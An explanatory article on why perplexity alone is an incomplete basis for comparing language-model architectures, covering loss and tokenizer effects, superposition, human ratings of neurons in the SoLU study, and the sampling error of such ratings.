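# Reporting interpretability metrics alongside perplexity when comparing language-model architectures

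## Perplexity and the parts of a model that get interpreted

A language model is a neural network that estimates the probability of each possible next token, which can be a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. Its architecture consists of the layers, the activation functions, the connections between layers and the routing of data through them. Its weights are the numbers it learns from text during training. To choose between two architectures, researchers usually train a model with each and compare their perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it did not see in training.

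Perplexity depends only on the probabilities a model outputs. Interpretability research studies what the internal parts of a trained network respond to and how those parts combine to produce an output. In *Softmax Linear Units*, a study from the AI company Anthropic, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) argued that many architectures may perform about equally well but differ greatly in how easy they are to reverse engineer. If so, a ranking by perplexity alone hides a difference that a designer might care about, which is the reason for reporting interpretability metrics as well.

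### From loss to perplexity

Take a text of T tokens. The loss is the average negative log-probability that the model gives to the token that really came next, and perplexity is the exponential of the loss. In the notation of Poelman and de Lhoneux (2026), in *Form and Meaning in Intrinsic Multilingual Evaluations*:

$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln P(w_t \mid w_{<t}), \qquad \text{PPL} = e^{L}$$

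Here $w_t$ is the token at position t and $w_{<t}$ stands for everything before it. Lower is better for both numbers. Suppose a model meets the four tokens of "The cat sat down" and gives them these (invented) probabilities:

| Token | Probability | Negative log (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| The | 0.10 | 2.303 |
| cat | 0.25 | 1.386 |
| sat | 0.50 | 0.693 |
| down | 0.80 | 0.223 |

The last column adds up to 4.605. Dividing by four gives a loss of 1.151, and $e^{1.151}$ is 3.16. The probabilities give the same number directly, since the four multiply to 0.01, the fourth root of 0.01 is 0.316, and one divided by 0.316 is 3.16. Perplexity is therefore the reciprocal of the geometric mean probability. A model that had to guess among 3.16 equally likely tokens at every step would get the same score, while a model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would score 1.

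The loss is in nats when the logarithm is natural and in bits when its base is 2. Dividing a loss in nats by ln 2, about 0.693, converts it to bits. The Gradient's *Evaluation Metrics for Language Modeling* gives the standard example of a three-bit loss, which is equivalent to choosing among $2^3 = 8$ equally likely options and so corresponds to a perplexity of 8.

Because perplexity is an exponential, a difference between two losses becomes a ratio between two perplexities:

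$$\frac{\text{PPL}_A}{\text{PPL}_B} = e^{L_A - L_B}$$

A loss gap of 0.02 nats means a perplexity ratio of $e^{0.02} = 1.0202$, or a difference of about 2%, whether the losses are 3.02 and 3.00 or 2.02 and 2.00. *Multi-Stream Residual Computation in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) converts loss gaps into percentage improvements the same way. Gaps this small are common in architecture work. *mHC* (Xie, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, reports how much the components of Hyper-Connections, a redesign that widens the path between layers, contributed. One component alone lowered the loss by 0.022, and all of them together lowered it by 0.027. If those figures are in nats, the usual unit, perplexity fell by 2.2% and 2.7%.

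A percentage difference in loss is easily confused with a percentage difference in perplexity. *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports a validation loss for one attention variant that is 2.4% above the baseline. If the baseline loss were 2.5 nats, the gap would be 0.06 nats, or about 6% in perplexity. The same variant lost 16 percentage points of average accuracy over twelve benchmarks, so a small gap in loss can be a poor guide even to how well a model performs, let alone how well people can understand it.

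### The same text cut into different tokens

The formula for the loss divides by T, which depends on the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. Suppose another tokenizer cuts "The cat sat down" into eight tokens, and a model using it gives the whole text the same probability as before, 0.01. The total is still 4.605 nats, but dividing it by eight gives a loss of 0.576 and a perplexity of 1.78, compared with 3.16 earlier, even though the two models predicted the text equally well.

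The usual repair divides by something that belongs to the text. Bits per byte (BPB) uses the number of bytes, B, that the text takes up in storage:

$$\text{BPB} = \frac{T}{B} \cdot \frac{L}{\ln 2}$$

"The cat sat down" is 16 bytes long. Both models encode it in 6.64 bits, so both score 0.415 bits per byte and neither has a false advantage.

Taylor and McCoy proposed an alternative that stays in units of perplexity. They pick a reference tokenizer, count its tokens $n_A$ on the test text, count the tokens $n_B$ of the model under test, and raise that model's perplexity to the power $n_B/n_A$. This spreads the total loss over the reference number of tokens. The correction reversed a ranking on WikiText-2, a standard test set drawn from Wikipedia. Mixtral 8x7B had a lower raw perplexity than Gemma 3 27B (4.104 against 4.740), but its tokenizer produced more tokens (328,704 against 294,912).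 After normalisation to the tokenizer of Llama 3, Gemma was slightly ahead, with 4.899 against Mixtral's 4.989.

Researchers disagree about how far these repairs go. *Objective vs. Search* (2026) states the common view that bits per byte is directly comparable across tokenizers, since the byte count is a property of the raw text. Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026) dispute this in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*. They test models that have learned nothing and give every token in the vocabulary the same probability. These models would all score the same if bits per byte were neutral, but on English web text the score is best at a vocabulary of about 24,000 tokens and worse on either side. A larger vocabulary means fewer tokens per byte but more bits per token, and the two effects do not cancel. Two published tokenizers of 200,000 tokens each differed by 0.88 bits per byte before any learning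 took place. These differences arise because tokenizers of this kind build their vocabularies from real text, so frequent strings become single tokens, and giving every token the same probability still makes ordinary text more probable than gibberish.

Their objection undermines the habit of crediting differences in bits per byte entirely to the model. Bits per byte still measures how compactly a model and its tokenizer together encode a text. Architecture comparisons can easily avoid the problem by giving every model the same tokenizer. T/B is then constant on any given text, so loss, perplexity and bits per byte all produce the same ranking.

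Even with a shared tokenizer, a longer context window can lower perplexity without any better modelling, because tokens near the start of a window have little text before them and are harder to predict. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) describes this effect and the overlapping windows that reduce it. Comparisons across languages are also biased because, as *Apples to Apples* (2026) points out, different scripts can need different numbers of bytes for the same content.

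### Inside a transformer block

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and carries one such vector per position through a stack of blocks. This running vector is the residual stream. A block contains an attention layer and a feedforward layer, and each of them computes an update and adds it to the stream. Xie and colleagues write the step as

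$$x_{l+1} = x_l + F(x_l, W_l)$$

where $x_l$ is the stream before layer l, $W_l$ the layer's weights and F whatever the layer computes. The plain $x_l$ on the right means that information from early layers can reach late ones unchanged.

The attention layer moves information between positions. For each position, it computes weights over that position and the earlier ones, then adds a weighted mixture of their contents to the stream. The feedforward layer processes each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix to get a longer vector, applies a nonlinear activation function, and multiplies the result by another matrix to bring it back to the width of the stream. After the last block, one more matrix converts the stream into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. For example, the 1.2-billion-parameter baseline of Zhao and colleagues has 24 blocks, a stream of 2,048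 numbers, and 5,632 numbers in the middle of each feedforward layer.

Changing the architecture means changing this design before training starts. Training one design twice from different random starting points produces different weights but does not change the architecture. Xie and colleagues separate micro-design, the inside of a block, from macro-design, the wiring between blocks. Replacing the activation function changes the micro-design, and widening the residual stream into several parallel streams changes the macro-design. Zhao and colleagues tested 19 changes to attention, feedforward layers, normalisation (the rescaling steps that keep the numbers in range) and residual connections. They kept the training text, its order, the tokenizer and the optimizer settings fixed. If these had varied, a difference in perplexity could have come from them instead of the architecture.

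### Neurons, features and circuits

Elhage and colleagues compare a network's weights to a compiled computer program. They compare its activations, the numbers it computes on a given input, to the program's variables. A line of code makes little sense unless the reader knows what its variables stand for, so much interpretability work starts with the activations.

The most obvious unit is the neuron, which is one coordinate of a feedforward layer's hidden activations, or one of the 5,632 numbers in the example above. Neurons are natural candidates because the activation function usually acts on each coordinate separately. The residual stream has no special coordinates, since one could rotate all its vectors, adjust the neighbouring weight matrices to match, and get the same outputs from different individual numbers.

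The wider term "feature" covers any unit of internal activity that someone proposes to interpret: a neuron, a direction in the space of activations, or an element of a learned dictionary. In a well-known example of a direction, subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "woman" gives a rough axis of gender.

Many neurons are hard to describe simply. A polysemantic neuron or feature responds to several unrelated things. Elhage and colleagues cite a vision-model neuron that responds to cat heads, the fronts of cars, and paws. They found polysemanticity especially severe in language models.

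One proposed cause is superposition, the hypothesis that a layer stores more features than it has neurons by letting them overlap. In a simple example with two neurons and no activation function, the neurons' activations are a point on a plane, and three features are arrows of length one, 120 degrees apart: A at (1, 0), B at (−0.5, 0.87) and C at (−0.5, −0.87). The reading for each feature is the projection of the activations onto its arrow. When only A is active, the reading for A is 1 and the readings for B and C are −0.5, so a rule that discards negative readings recovers A exactly. When A and B are active together, each reads 0.5 instead of 1. When all three are active, the arrows cancel and every reading is 0. The scheme works as long as the features seldom occur together. Each neuron takes part in at least two features, so each is polysemantic. Packing features this way may also lower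 the loss, in which case perplexity would improve as interpretability got worse.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrated the mechanism in networks small enough to understand completely. But polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition. The LessWrong forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists other causes of polysemanticity. For instance, if the plane in the last example held just two features, at right angles to each other but at 45 degrees to the neuron axes, both neurons would respond to both features even though there would be no more features than neurons.

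A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a tool for recovering overlapping features. It is a small separate network, which researchers usually train once the language model is finished, and it rewrites each activation vector x as a sum of a few dictionary features:

$$x \approx b + \sum_i c_i d_i$$

Each $d_i$ is a direction from the dictionary, b is a constant offset, and $c_i$ is the coefficient of feature i for this particular vector. The dictionary typically holds many more directions than x has coordinates, and training pushes most coefficients to zero (hence "sparse"). In the two-neuron example, an ideal SAE would learn the three arrows, and for the activation (−0.5, 0.87) it would return the coefficients 0, 1 and 0. SAE features depend on the autoencoder as well as the model, since another autoencoder fitted to the same activations can produce a different dictionary.

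A circuit is a set of parts, such as neurons or features, that together suffice for one task when the rest of the model is removed. Suppose the task is to close a quotation with the same kind of mark that opened it. The circuit might consist of a feature that records whether the opening mark was single or double, an attention component that carries this information forward, and the few weights that turn it into a prediction. Researchers test a proposed circuit by ablation. They remove the rest of the model, or fix its activations at their mean values, and check whether the model still performs the task.

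### Putting two scores side by side

Architectures often end training at different losses, so a difference in interpretability could just reflect that one model learned more. Comparing models trained to the same loss avoids this problem. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) used this control for another internal property, comparing unusually large activations across residual-stream designs at matched validation loss.

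When the models' losses differ, it helps to find the frontier, the set of models that no other model beats on both perplexity and interpretability. Suppose model A has a perplexity of 17 and an interpretability score of 0.55, model B has 16 and 0.60, and model C has 15 and 0.40. B and C are on the frontier, but A is not, because B beats it on both measures.

Both methods need a number for interpretability, but the field has not agreed on a single measure. Each existing metric measures one part of interpretability. The share of neurons that a person can name describes individual units but not how they work together. The size of a circuit shows how much of the model someone would have to study for one task, but a small circuit can still consist of parts that nobody can name. A single change can also improve one part of interpretability while making another worse. Elhage and colleagues found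 that a new activation function made more neurons easy to interpret, but they also found evidence that it made some of the remaining features harder to find.

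## Why a better perplexity need not mean a more interpretable model

Perplexity depends only on output probabilities, so two networks can have the same perplexity on every text even if a person could understand the internals of only one. Whether lower perplexity tends to come with less interpretable internals is an empirical question, and most of the evidence below comes from small artificial networks and an older family of text models.

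### Identical outputs, different internals

A pair of such networks is easy to build wherever a model has a linear representation, here a vector h that the next layer simply multiplies by a matrix W. Pick any invertible matrix M, multiply h by M, and replace W with $WM^{-1}$. The two changes cancel:

$$(W M^{-1})(M h) = W h$$

Suppose h has two coordinates. The first is 1 when the text is in French, and the second is 1 when the text is inside a quotation. Let W = (3, 5), and let M turn (a, b) into (a + b, a − b). Then $WM^{-1}$ is (4, −1).

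| Input | h | Wh | Mh | $(WM^{-1})(Mh)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French, no quotation | (1, 0) | 3 | (1, 1) | 4 − 1 = 3 |
| Quotation, not French | (0, 1) | 5 | (1, −1) | 4 + 1 = 5 |

Each coordinate of h has one meaning, while each coordinate of Mh responds to both French and quotations. The next layer computes the same numbers either way, so the two networks produce the same outputs on any text and the same score on any benchmark. *Toy Models of Superposition* uses this construction to explain why individual coordinates of a word embedding have no special status. In the residual stream, the rescaling steps limit M roughly to rotations.

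How much this matters depends on the method of interpretation. The second network would be much harder to interpret for a researcher who reads single coordinates, but no harder for one who searches for directions, since (1, 1) and (1, −1) are still at right angles. Other choices of M can make the search for directions harder too, by making two feature directions almost parallel without changing any output.

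The construction fails for the neurons of a feedforward layer because an activation function is applied between the two matrices. ReLU, for example, replaces negative numbers with zero, so it turns (2, −1) into (2, 0). Multiplying by M first gives (1, 3), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and $M^{-1}$ then returns (2, −1) instead of (2, 0). Features therefore have some reason to line up with neurons, but they often don't, for reasons that involve the loss itself.

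### How packing features together lowers the loss

The networks in *Toy Models of Superposition* squeeze the values of many features into fewer numbers and then try to restore them. For a purely linear network, the loss has roughly this form:

$$L \sim \sum_i I_i\left(1-\lVert W_i\rVert^2\right)^2 + \sum_{i \neq j} I_j\,(W_j \cdot W_i)^2$$

$W_i$ is the direction that represents feature i, and $I_i$ is how much that feature matters to the task. The first sum shrinks as the network represents more features. The second sum is interference, and it grows when directions overlap. In a linear network, interference always cancels the gain, so storing more features than there are dimensions never helps. A ReLU at the output changes this because it discards negative interference.

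The smallest case has two features, A and B, and a single number to store them in. Suppose each feature is active with probability p and, when active, takes a random value between 0 and 1. One network could store only A and always output the average value for B, with an expected squared error of $p/3 - p^2/4$. Another could store the difference A − B, reading a positive number as A and a negative number as B. This is exact unless both features are active, so its expected squared error is $p^2/3$.

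If the features are active 10% of the time, the first network has an error of 0.031 and the second 0.003. If they are active 90% of the time, the errors are 0.098 and 0.27. The two designs have equal error at p = 4/7. Sharing has the lower error below that and the higher error above it.

The same thing happens with actual neurons. *Toy Models of Superposition* also tested networks with five hidden ReLU neurons that had to handle ten features, training 1,000 networks for each setting displayed and keeping the one with the lowest loss. When each feature was active at least about half the time, the lowest-loss network had only monosemantic neurons, which each respond to a single feature. When each feature was active 5% to 8% of the time, it stored eight features and all five of its neurons were polysemantic, each responding to more than one feature.

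Many features of language are far rarer than that. A person of modest fame may come up less than once in a million tokens. A language model with a fixed number of neurons therefore probably gains a lot from superposition. In the toy networks, a penalty on the total size of the hidden activations was enough to remove superposition, but it raised the loss. An architecture designed to keep neurons monosemantic could likewise have worse perplexity than one that allows superposition.

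This is a reason to expect a conflict, but it does not demonstrate one. The toy networks restore synthetic data, and *Toy Models of Superposition* leaves open how much carries over to real models. It also points out that designers are limited by computation rather than by the number of neurons. A mixture-of-experts model, which splits its neurons into groups and runs only a few groups on each token, can have many more neurons for the same computation, so it might gain less from sharing them. A review of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), calls superposition "a consequence of architectural permissiveness" and denies that it is inevitable. If that is right, the size of the conflict will differ between architectures and cannot be inferred from perplexity.

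### Equal losses, different neurons

Training can also produce networks that tie on loss while using their neurons in quite different ways. Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022), in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, generated inputs from 512 possible features, each present 1/64 of the time, so that a typical input contained eight. They compressed the 512 values into 64 numbers with a random projection and trained a network with 1,024 hidden ReLU neurons to recover the originals. Since they had made the features themselves, they could score every neuron exactly:

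$$r_i = \frac{\max_j h_i(F_j)}{\sum_j \max(0,\, h_i(F_j))}$$

Here $h_i(F_j)$ is the activation of neuron i when feature j alone is present at full strength. Their formula also adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. A neuron that responds with 0.8 to one feature and 0.2 to each of two others scores 0.8/1.2, or 0.67. They counted a neuron as monosemantic if it scored above 0.999, a threshold they admit is arbitrary.

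Changing the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, was enough to produce very different networks. Low rates produced many polysemantic neurons, most of which fired for most of the features. At the highest rate, 503 of the 512 features had one dedicated neuron, five had two each, and the remaining four had neurons scoring between 0.9 and 0.999. Jermyn and colleagues describe the final losses as indistinguishable, although one of their captions mentions a slightly lower loss at higher rates. Someone comparing only the losses would not have seen how much the networks differed. The networks all had the same architecture, so a difference in interpretability between two architectures could also come from a training setting.

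The number of monosemantic neurons can also keep rising after the loss has levelled off. This happened when some features were much more common than others, as is true of words. Jermyn and colleagues suspect that the network was still learning rare features, each of which barely affects the loss.

They also found a way to steer training. A neuron's bias is a constant added to its input before the activation function, and a negative bias makes the neuron ignore weak signals, which in this task mostly come from interference. Starting with biases around −1 led to highly monosemantic networks at every learning rate they tried. Comparing these with networks that started from ordinary biases shows when monosemantic neurons cost something:

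| Hidden neurons, for 512 features | Loss of the more monosemantic network |
|---|---|
| 16 to 128 | indistinguishable |
| 256, 384 and 512 | slightly worse |
| more than 512 | better |

In these networks, the trade-off exists over only part of the range, and it reverses once there are enough neurons. Jermyn and colleagues tentatively believe that polysemanticity is how a network compensates for having too few neurons for the task. In a variant of the task, where 2,048 neurons had to recover absolute values, the more monosemantic networks consistently had lower loss, so selecting on loss would have picked the more interpretable network.

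If the superposition hypothesis is right, language models belong in one of the first two rows. Moving to the last row means widening the layers, which takes more computation. Jermyn and colleagues tried to avoid the extra computation by deleting connections at random, but this raised the loss so much that ordinary dense layers did better with the same computation.

### Topic models that predicted better and made less sense

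An early large-scale measurement of the conflict came from topic models, which researchers used to sort large text collections well before transformers. A topic model treats each document as a mixture of topics, each a list of probabilities over the vocabulary. A topic about computing would give high probability to "computer", "internet" and "machine". Researchers usually compared these models by held-out likelihood, the probability a model gives to unseen documents, which ranks models the same way as perplexity. They also assumed that the topics meant something to people.

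In *Reading Tea Leaves* (2009), Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues tested that assumption on three kinds of topic model. Probabilistic latent semantic indexing (pLSI) fits each document's mixture of topics separately. Latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA) assumes that all the mixtures come from one distribution, in which topics occur almost independently. The correlated topic model (CTM) drops the independence, so a document about genetics can be more likely to also be about disease. Chang and colleagues trained each kind with 50, 100 and 150 topics on 8,447 *New York Times* articles and on 10,000 Wikipedia articles, setting aside 20% of the documents for testing.

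Their log likelihoods per word, converted to perplexity on the assumption that the logarithms are natural, are as follows:

| Corpus | Topics | LDA | CTM | pLSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *New York Times* | 50 | **1,512** | 1,531 | 1,538 |
| *New York Times* | 100 | 1,445 | **1,429** | 1,456 |
| *New York Times* | 150 | 1,405 | 1,403 | **1,392** |
| Wikipedia | 50 | **1,855** | 1,869 | 1,878 |
| Wikipedia | 100 | 1,742 | **1,700** | 1,763 |
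| Wikipedia | 150 | 1,680 | **1,615** | 1,695 |

Chang and colleagues call CTM the best predictor in most cases. It has the best likelihood in only three of the six rows of their table, but it scores best in five on their other predictive measure, the average rank a model gives to the words that occur.

To find out whether the topics made sense, they paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, to do two tasks. In word intrusion, a worker sees the five most probable words of a topic, shuffled together with one intruder, a word that is improbable in this topic but probable in another. In *dog, cat, horse, apple, pig, cow* the intruder is easy to spot. The score, model precision, is the fraction of the S workers who find it:

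$$MP_k^m = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} \mathbf{1}\left(i_{k,s}^m = \omega_k^m\right)$$

The precision of topic k in model m is the fraction of workers whose pick, $i_{k,s}^m$ for worker s, matches the true intruder, $\omega_k^m$. Eight workers did each task. One LDA topic contained *committee, legislation, proposal, republican* and *taxis*, and seven of the eight picked "taxis", which the model had placed in the topic. At most one worker could have picked the true intruder, so the topic's precision was at most 1/8.

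Topic intrusion tests whether a model assigns sensible topics to documents. The worker reads a title and the first few sentences, then sees four topics, each shown as its eight most probable words. Three are the document's most probable topics and the fourth is an intruder drawn from the improbable ones. The score is the topic log odds:

$$TLO_d^m = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\left(\log \hat\theta^m_{d,*} - \log \hat\theta^m_{d,s}\right)$$

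$\hat\theta^m_{d,*}$ is the share of document d that the model assigns to the true intruder, and $\hat\theta^m_{d,s}$ is the share it assigns to the topic that worker s picked. If every worker picks the intruder, the score is 0, the maximum. Suppose six workers pick an intruder with a share of 0.01 and two pick a topic with a share of 0.20 instead. Each mistake contributes log(0.01/0.20), about −3, and the average over all eight workers is −0.75. A mistake lowers the score more when the model assigns a larger share to the topic the worker picked.

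LDA did best on word intrusion in most cases, and CTM, the supposedly better predictor, did worst. LDA and pLSI also generally beat CTM on topic intrusion. Chang and colleagues found that precision tended to fall as held-out likelihood rose on both corpora. Topic log odds stayed nearly constant for LDA and pLSI as the number of topics grew, while for CTM they fell as likelihood rose.

Part of this result may come from the test. CTM finds topics that tend to occur together, so an intruder drawn from a related topic may fool people even when the topic itself is coherent. The trend lines also combine models that differ in both design and number of topics. Adding topics raises the likelihood and, as Chang and colleagues suggest, makes topics too fine-grained to be useful. With only nine fitted models per corpus, it is hard to separate this effect from the effect of a model's design. Still, the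 result is enough to refute the assumption that better prediction brings more meaningful topics.

The topic-model result carries over to transformers only in part. Likelihood doesn't measure internal representations in either kind of model, so a model with better likelihood could be less interpretable in both cases. The intruder test also carries over, and researchers have since adapted it to the features of neural networks. But a topic comes with a readable list of words, whereas a neuron has only a numerical activation, so someone has to collect the texts that activate it before anyone can judge it. Topic models also ignore word order and have no stack of layers, so they don't show whether people can follow a transformer's computation from input to output. The suspected causes of lower interpretability differ as well, with correlated and overly fine topics in topic models and overlapping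 features in transformers. For these reasons, the slope of the 2009 trend line is not a sound basis for forecasts about language models.

### Perplexity as a guide to accuracy and to the cues a model uses

Perplexity has other weaknesses as a criterion for choosing between models. These concern only the models' outputs, so they would matter even to someone with no interest in the internals.

*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) examines whether the model with lower perplexity is the more accurate one. Its first result is a proof about copying strings of bits, which covers transformers with most of the position encodings in common use. If such a model can confidently copy one string however long it gets, then at some length there is another string that it copies wrongly at almost the same perplexity. The proof constructs this second string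 by flipping one bit of the first. In a long enough input, the flip hardly changes the model's output, so the model reproduces the original string, and the error barely raises the average loss. For example, if a model gives the flipped bit in a 1,000-bit string a probability of 0.001 and every other bit a probability near 1, the average loss is 6.9/1,000, or 0.0069 nats. The copy is wrong, but its perplexity is 1.007, close to the perfect value of 1.

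Their second result concerns confidence. Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions with accuracy a and always gives its chosen answer the same probability, 1 − γ. Its loss is

$$L = -a\log(1-\gamma) - (1-a)\log\gamma$$

A model that is right 90% of the time with 90% confidence has an average loss of 0.325 nats. A model that is right 92% of the time with 99% confidence has an average loss of 0.378 nats, because each mistake has a loss of 4.6 nats. Someone choosing by perplexity would pick the less accurate model. At 99% confidence, the second model would need about 93.1% accuracy to match the first model's loss.

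Veličković and colleagues trained a transformer to say whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones, and saved it every 100 steps. On strings of the lengths it had trained on, up to 16 bits, loss and accuracy (measured by an F1 score) had a correlation of −0.94, so lower perplexity usually meant higher accuracy. On strings of 128 bits the correlation was positive, and the most accurate saved version had one of the worst perplexities. This is close to a worst case, because transformers are notoriously bad at extending the task to longer inputs. Most architecture comparisons use test text that resembles the training text, where perplexity predicts accuracy much better.

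A model can also get the right answer from the wrong cue. *Is my model perplexed for the right reason?* (Prins, Punzo and colleagues, 2026) tests for this with pairs of sentences that differ in one or a few pivotal words, such as "Katherine can't help herself" and "Katherine can't help himself". A good model should assign higher perplexity to the second sentence. If it relies on the grammatical cue, most of the increase should come from "himself". For four open models with 3 to 7 billion parameters, the paper measures the share of the perplexity difference that comes from the pivotal words.

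The share was higher for pivotal words than for others, but these words seldom accounted for the whole difference. When the measure corrects for what a typical token contributes, they accounted for at most half of the difference in the tasks on pronoun agreement and animacy (whether a noun names a living thing). In sentences about stereotypes, part of the difference came from the final full stop. Accuracy did not track the share, and models scored well on pronoun agreement without showing the expected pattern.

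A share below one is weaker evidence of a wrong cue than it may seem, because an odd word can make everything after it harder to predict, even for a model that used the right cue. Prins and colleagues do establish that a single perplexity figure for a sentence doesn't show which words were hard to predict. They get the word-by-word detail from the output probabilities alone. No refinement based only on output probabilities could help with the French-and-quotation example, where the outputs are identical token by token.

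### Perplexity as the only criterion

Using perplexity as the only criterion for comparing architectures is a mistake, because nobody designed it to measure interpretability. A researcher who chooses the architecture with the lower perplexity is also making a choice about interpretability, without having examined it. Chang and colleagues point out that topic modellers had a similar habit of comparing models on likelihood and then printing lists of words to show that the topics were meaningful.

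When two architectures predict about equally well, designers can use an interpretability metric to choose between them. The activation function that Elhage and colleagues proposed made more neurons interpretable at about the same loss, and researchers have found smaller circuits in sparse transformers than in dense ones of equal loss. In other cases, designers have to decide how much perplexity they will give up for interpretability. An architecture with 2% higher perplexity and twice as many interpretable neurons might suit a laboratory that studies models but not a company that sells access to them, and neither can make that decision from perplexity alone.

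Dropping perplexity would be a worse mistake than reporting it alone. A model that ignores its input and always outputs the overall word frequencies of the language is easy to understand, so it would score higher on interpretability than every transformer despite predicting text poorly.

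## Human ratings of neurons and features

The most direct way to find out whether people can understand a neuron is to show them text that activates it and ask whether they see a pattern. Elhage and colleagues used such ratings to compare two transformer designs with almost the same loss, so a designer could not use perplexity to choose between them. Their study is a good introduction to the method and its weaknesses, some of which they pointed out in a note added after publication.

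### Softmax linear units

Transformers often use the activation function GeLU, which is close to x · sigmoid(1.7x). The sigmoid turns one number into a value between 0 and 1, so a neuron's output depends only on its own input. Elhage and colleagues replaced the sigmoid with softmax, which turns a whole list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1. They named the result a softmax linear unit, or SoLU:

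$$\text{SoLU}(x) = x \cdot \text{softmax}(x), \qquad \text{softmax}(x)_i = \frac{e^{x_i}}{\sum_j e^{x_j}}$$

The multiplication goes coordinate by coordinate. Each neuron now competes with the others in its layer, as three small examples from the study illustrate:

| Input | Output of SoLU |
|---|---|
| (4, 1, 4, 1) | about (2, 0, 2, 0) |
| (4, 0, 0, 0) | about (4, 0, 0, 0) |
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | exactly (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) |

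In the first row, each 4 gets a share of 54.6/114.6, or 0.48, and comes out as about 2, while the 1s shrink to almost 0. A feature on a single neuron, as in (4, 0, 0, 0), passes through almost unchanged, but one spread evenly over four neurons, as in (1, 1, 1, 1), shrinks to a quarter of its size. Superposition spreads features over several neurons, so SoLU should discourage it and leave fewer polysemantic neurons.

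In preliminary experiments, SoLU alone seemed to make neurons much more interpretable, but it also made the models perform like ordinary models 30% to 50% smaller. The loss was greater for larger models. The superposition hypothesis predicts such a loss.

Elhage and colleagues recovered the lost performance by adding a LayerNorm directly after SoLU. A LayerNorm subtracts a vector's mean from every coordinate and divides by the standard deviation. They then trained pairs of models, with and without the new activation, from one layer up to 64 layers and about 50 billion parameters. In most pairs, the losses differed by no more than about 0.01 nats, which is about 1% in perplexity and equivalent to changing the model's size by 5% or less. SoLU models did better on arithmetic and worse on the trivia benchmark TriviaQA, with no overall trend across benchmarks. SoLU slowed training by less than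 1%. They reused the baseline's training settings without tuning them for SoLU, so the comparison probably doesn't favor SoLU.

### Rating 660 neurons

Three of the study's authors, Nelson Elhage, Tristan Hume and Dario Amodei, rated the neurons. For each neuron they typically saw 20 snippets of text, each a few paragraphs long and containing tokens that activated the neuron strongly. Shades of red showed how strongly each token activated it. A rater spent one to two minutes looking for a theme and marked the neuron as interpretable if a single rule or category explained at least 80% of the strongest activations. The rule could be as narrow as the word "apple" or as broad as any phrase relating to music.

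The raters judged 60 neurons from the baseline and 60 from the SoLU model at each of five sizes (1, 16, 24, 40 and 64 layers), 600 in all. As a control, they also judged 60 neurons from a 16-layer model with the extra LayerNorm but not SoLU, because the new design had introduced both changes at once. The neurons appeared in random order, and the raters did not know which model each one came from. Blinding was especially important because the raters had designed the SoLU model and could have rated a borderline neuron either way.

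| Model | Baseline | SoLU with LayerNorm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 40 layers | about 35% | about 60% |
| 64 layers | 33% | 42% |

The LayerNorm-only model scored about halfway between the other two 16-layer models. Elhage and colleagues did not know why the gain was smaller at 64 layers. Neurons in the largest model may represent more sophisticated concepts that take longer than two minutes to recognise. Alternatively, SoLU itself may have less effect in deep models.

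These percentages measure raters' first impressions. Other researchers devoted two papers, with seven lines of evidence, to a handful of curve-detecting neurons in a vision model, and nobody can do that for 660 neurons. Raters who look only briefly will approve some neurons whose apparent theme would not hold up under closer study, and will reject others that follow a simple rule they didn't think of. If these errors are about equally common in both models, they distort the comparison less than they distort the percentages themselves.

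### What a sample of sixty can establish

A different sample of 60 neurons would have given somewhat different percentages. If a fraction p of n sampled neurons passes, the standard errors of the fraction and of a difference between two fractions are

$$\text{SE}(p) = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}, \qquad \text{SE}(p_1-p_2) = \sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n_1}+\frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n_2}}$$

At 64 layers, the errors of the two fractions are 6.1 and 6.4 percentage points, and the error of the difference is 8.8 points. The observed gap was 9 points. A 95% interval runs from about −8 to +26, so the data are compatible with no gain at all and also with the 25-point gain of the smaller models. Combining the four smaller sizes gives 240 neurons a side and a much firmer result:

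| Comparison | Gap (points) | Standard error | Gap ÷ error |
|---|---|---|---|
| SoLU against baseline, 1 to 40 layers | 25 | 4.4 | 5.7 |
| SoLU against baseline, 64 layers | 9 | 8.8 | 1.0 |
| LayerNorm only against baseline, 16 layers | about 12.5 | 8.9 | 1.4 |
| Gain up to 40 layers against gain at 64 | 16 | 9.8 | 1.6 |

The last row is weak evidence for the sharp transition that Elhage and colleagues describe at around 50 billion parameters. There is stronger evidence that the largest SoLU model had fewer readable neurons than the smaller SoLU models (42% against 60%, a difference of 2.5 standard errors). The result for the LayerNorm control lies about 1.4 standard errors from each neighbouring result, so the LayerNorm alone might account for none of the gain or all of it. The raters would have needed about 230 neurons from each model to bring the error at 64 layers down to half the observed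 gap, which would have taken roughly eleven and a half hours at a minute and a half per neuron.

The formula accounts only for variation from the choice of neurons. A second training run of the same design could also give a different result, as Jermyn and colleagues' toy networks did when only the learning rate changed. The consistent gap across four sizes reduces this concern somewhat, because each size involved a separate pair of trained models.

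Small samples are still common. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) presents a transformer that keeps only a few neurons active at a time, and reports that all 20 neurons in a random sample responded to a specific concept, such as planning verbs or loud sounds. This is a strong result, but if the true share were 86%, all 20 neurons in a random sample would still do so about 5% of the time. A high share in one model also doesn't establish an advantage over another, which would require the same people to judge neurons from both, mixed together and unlabelled.

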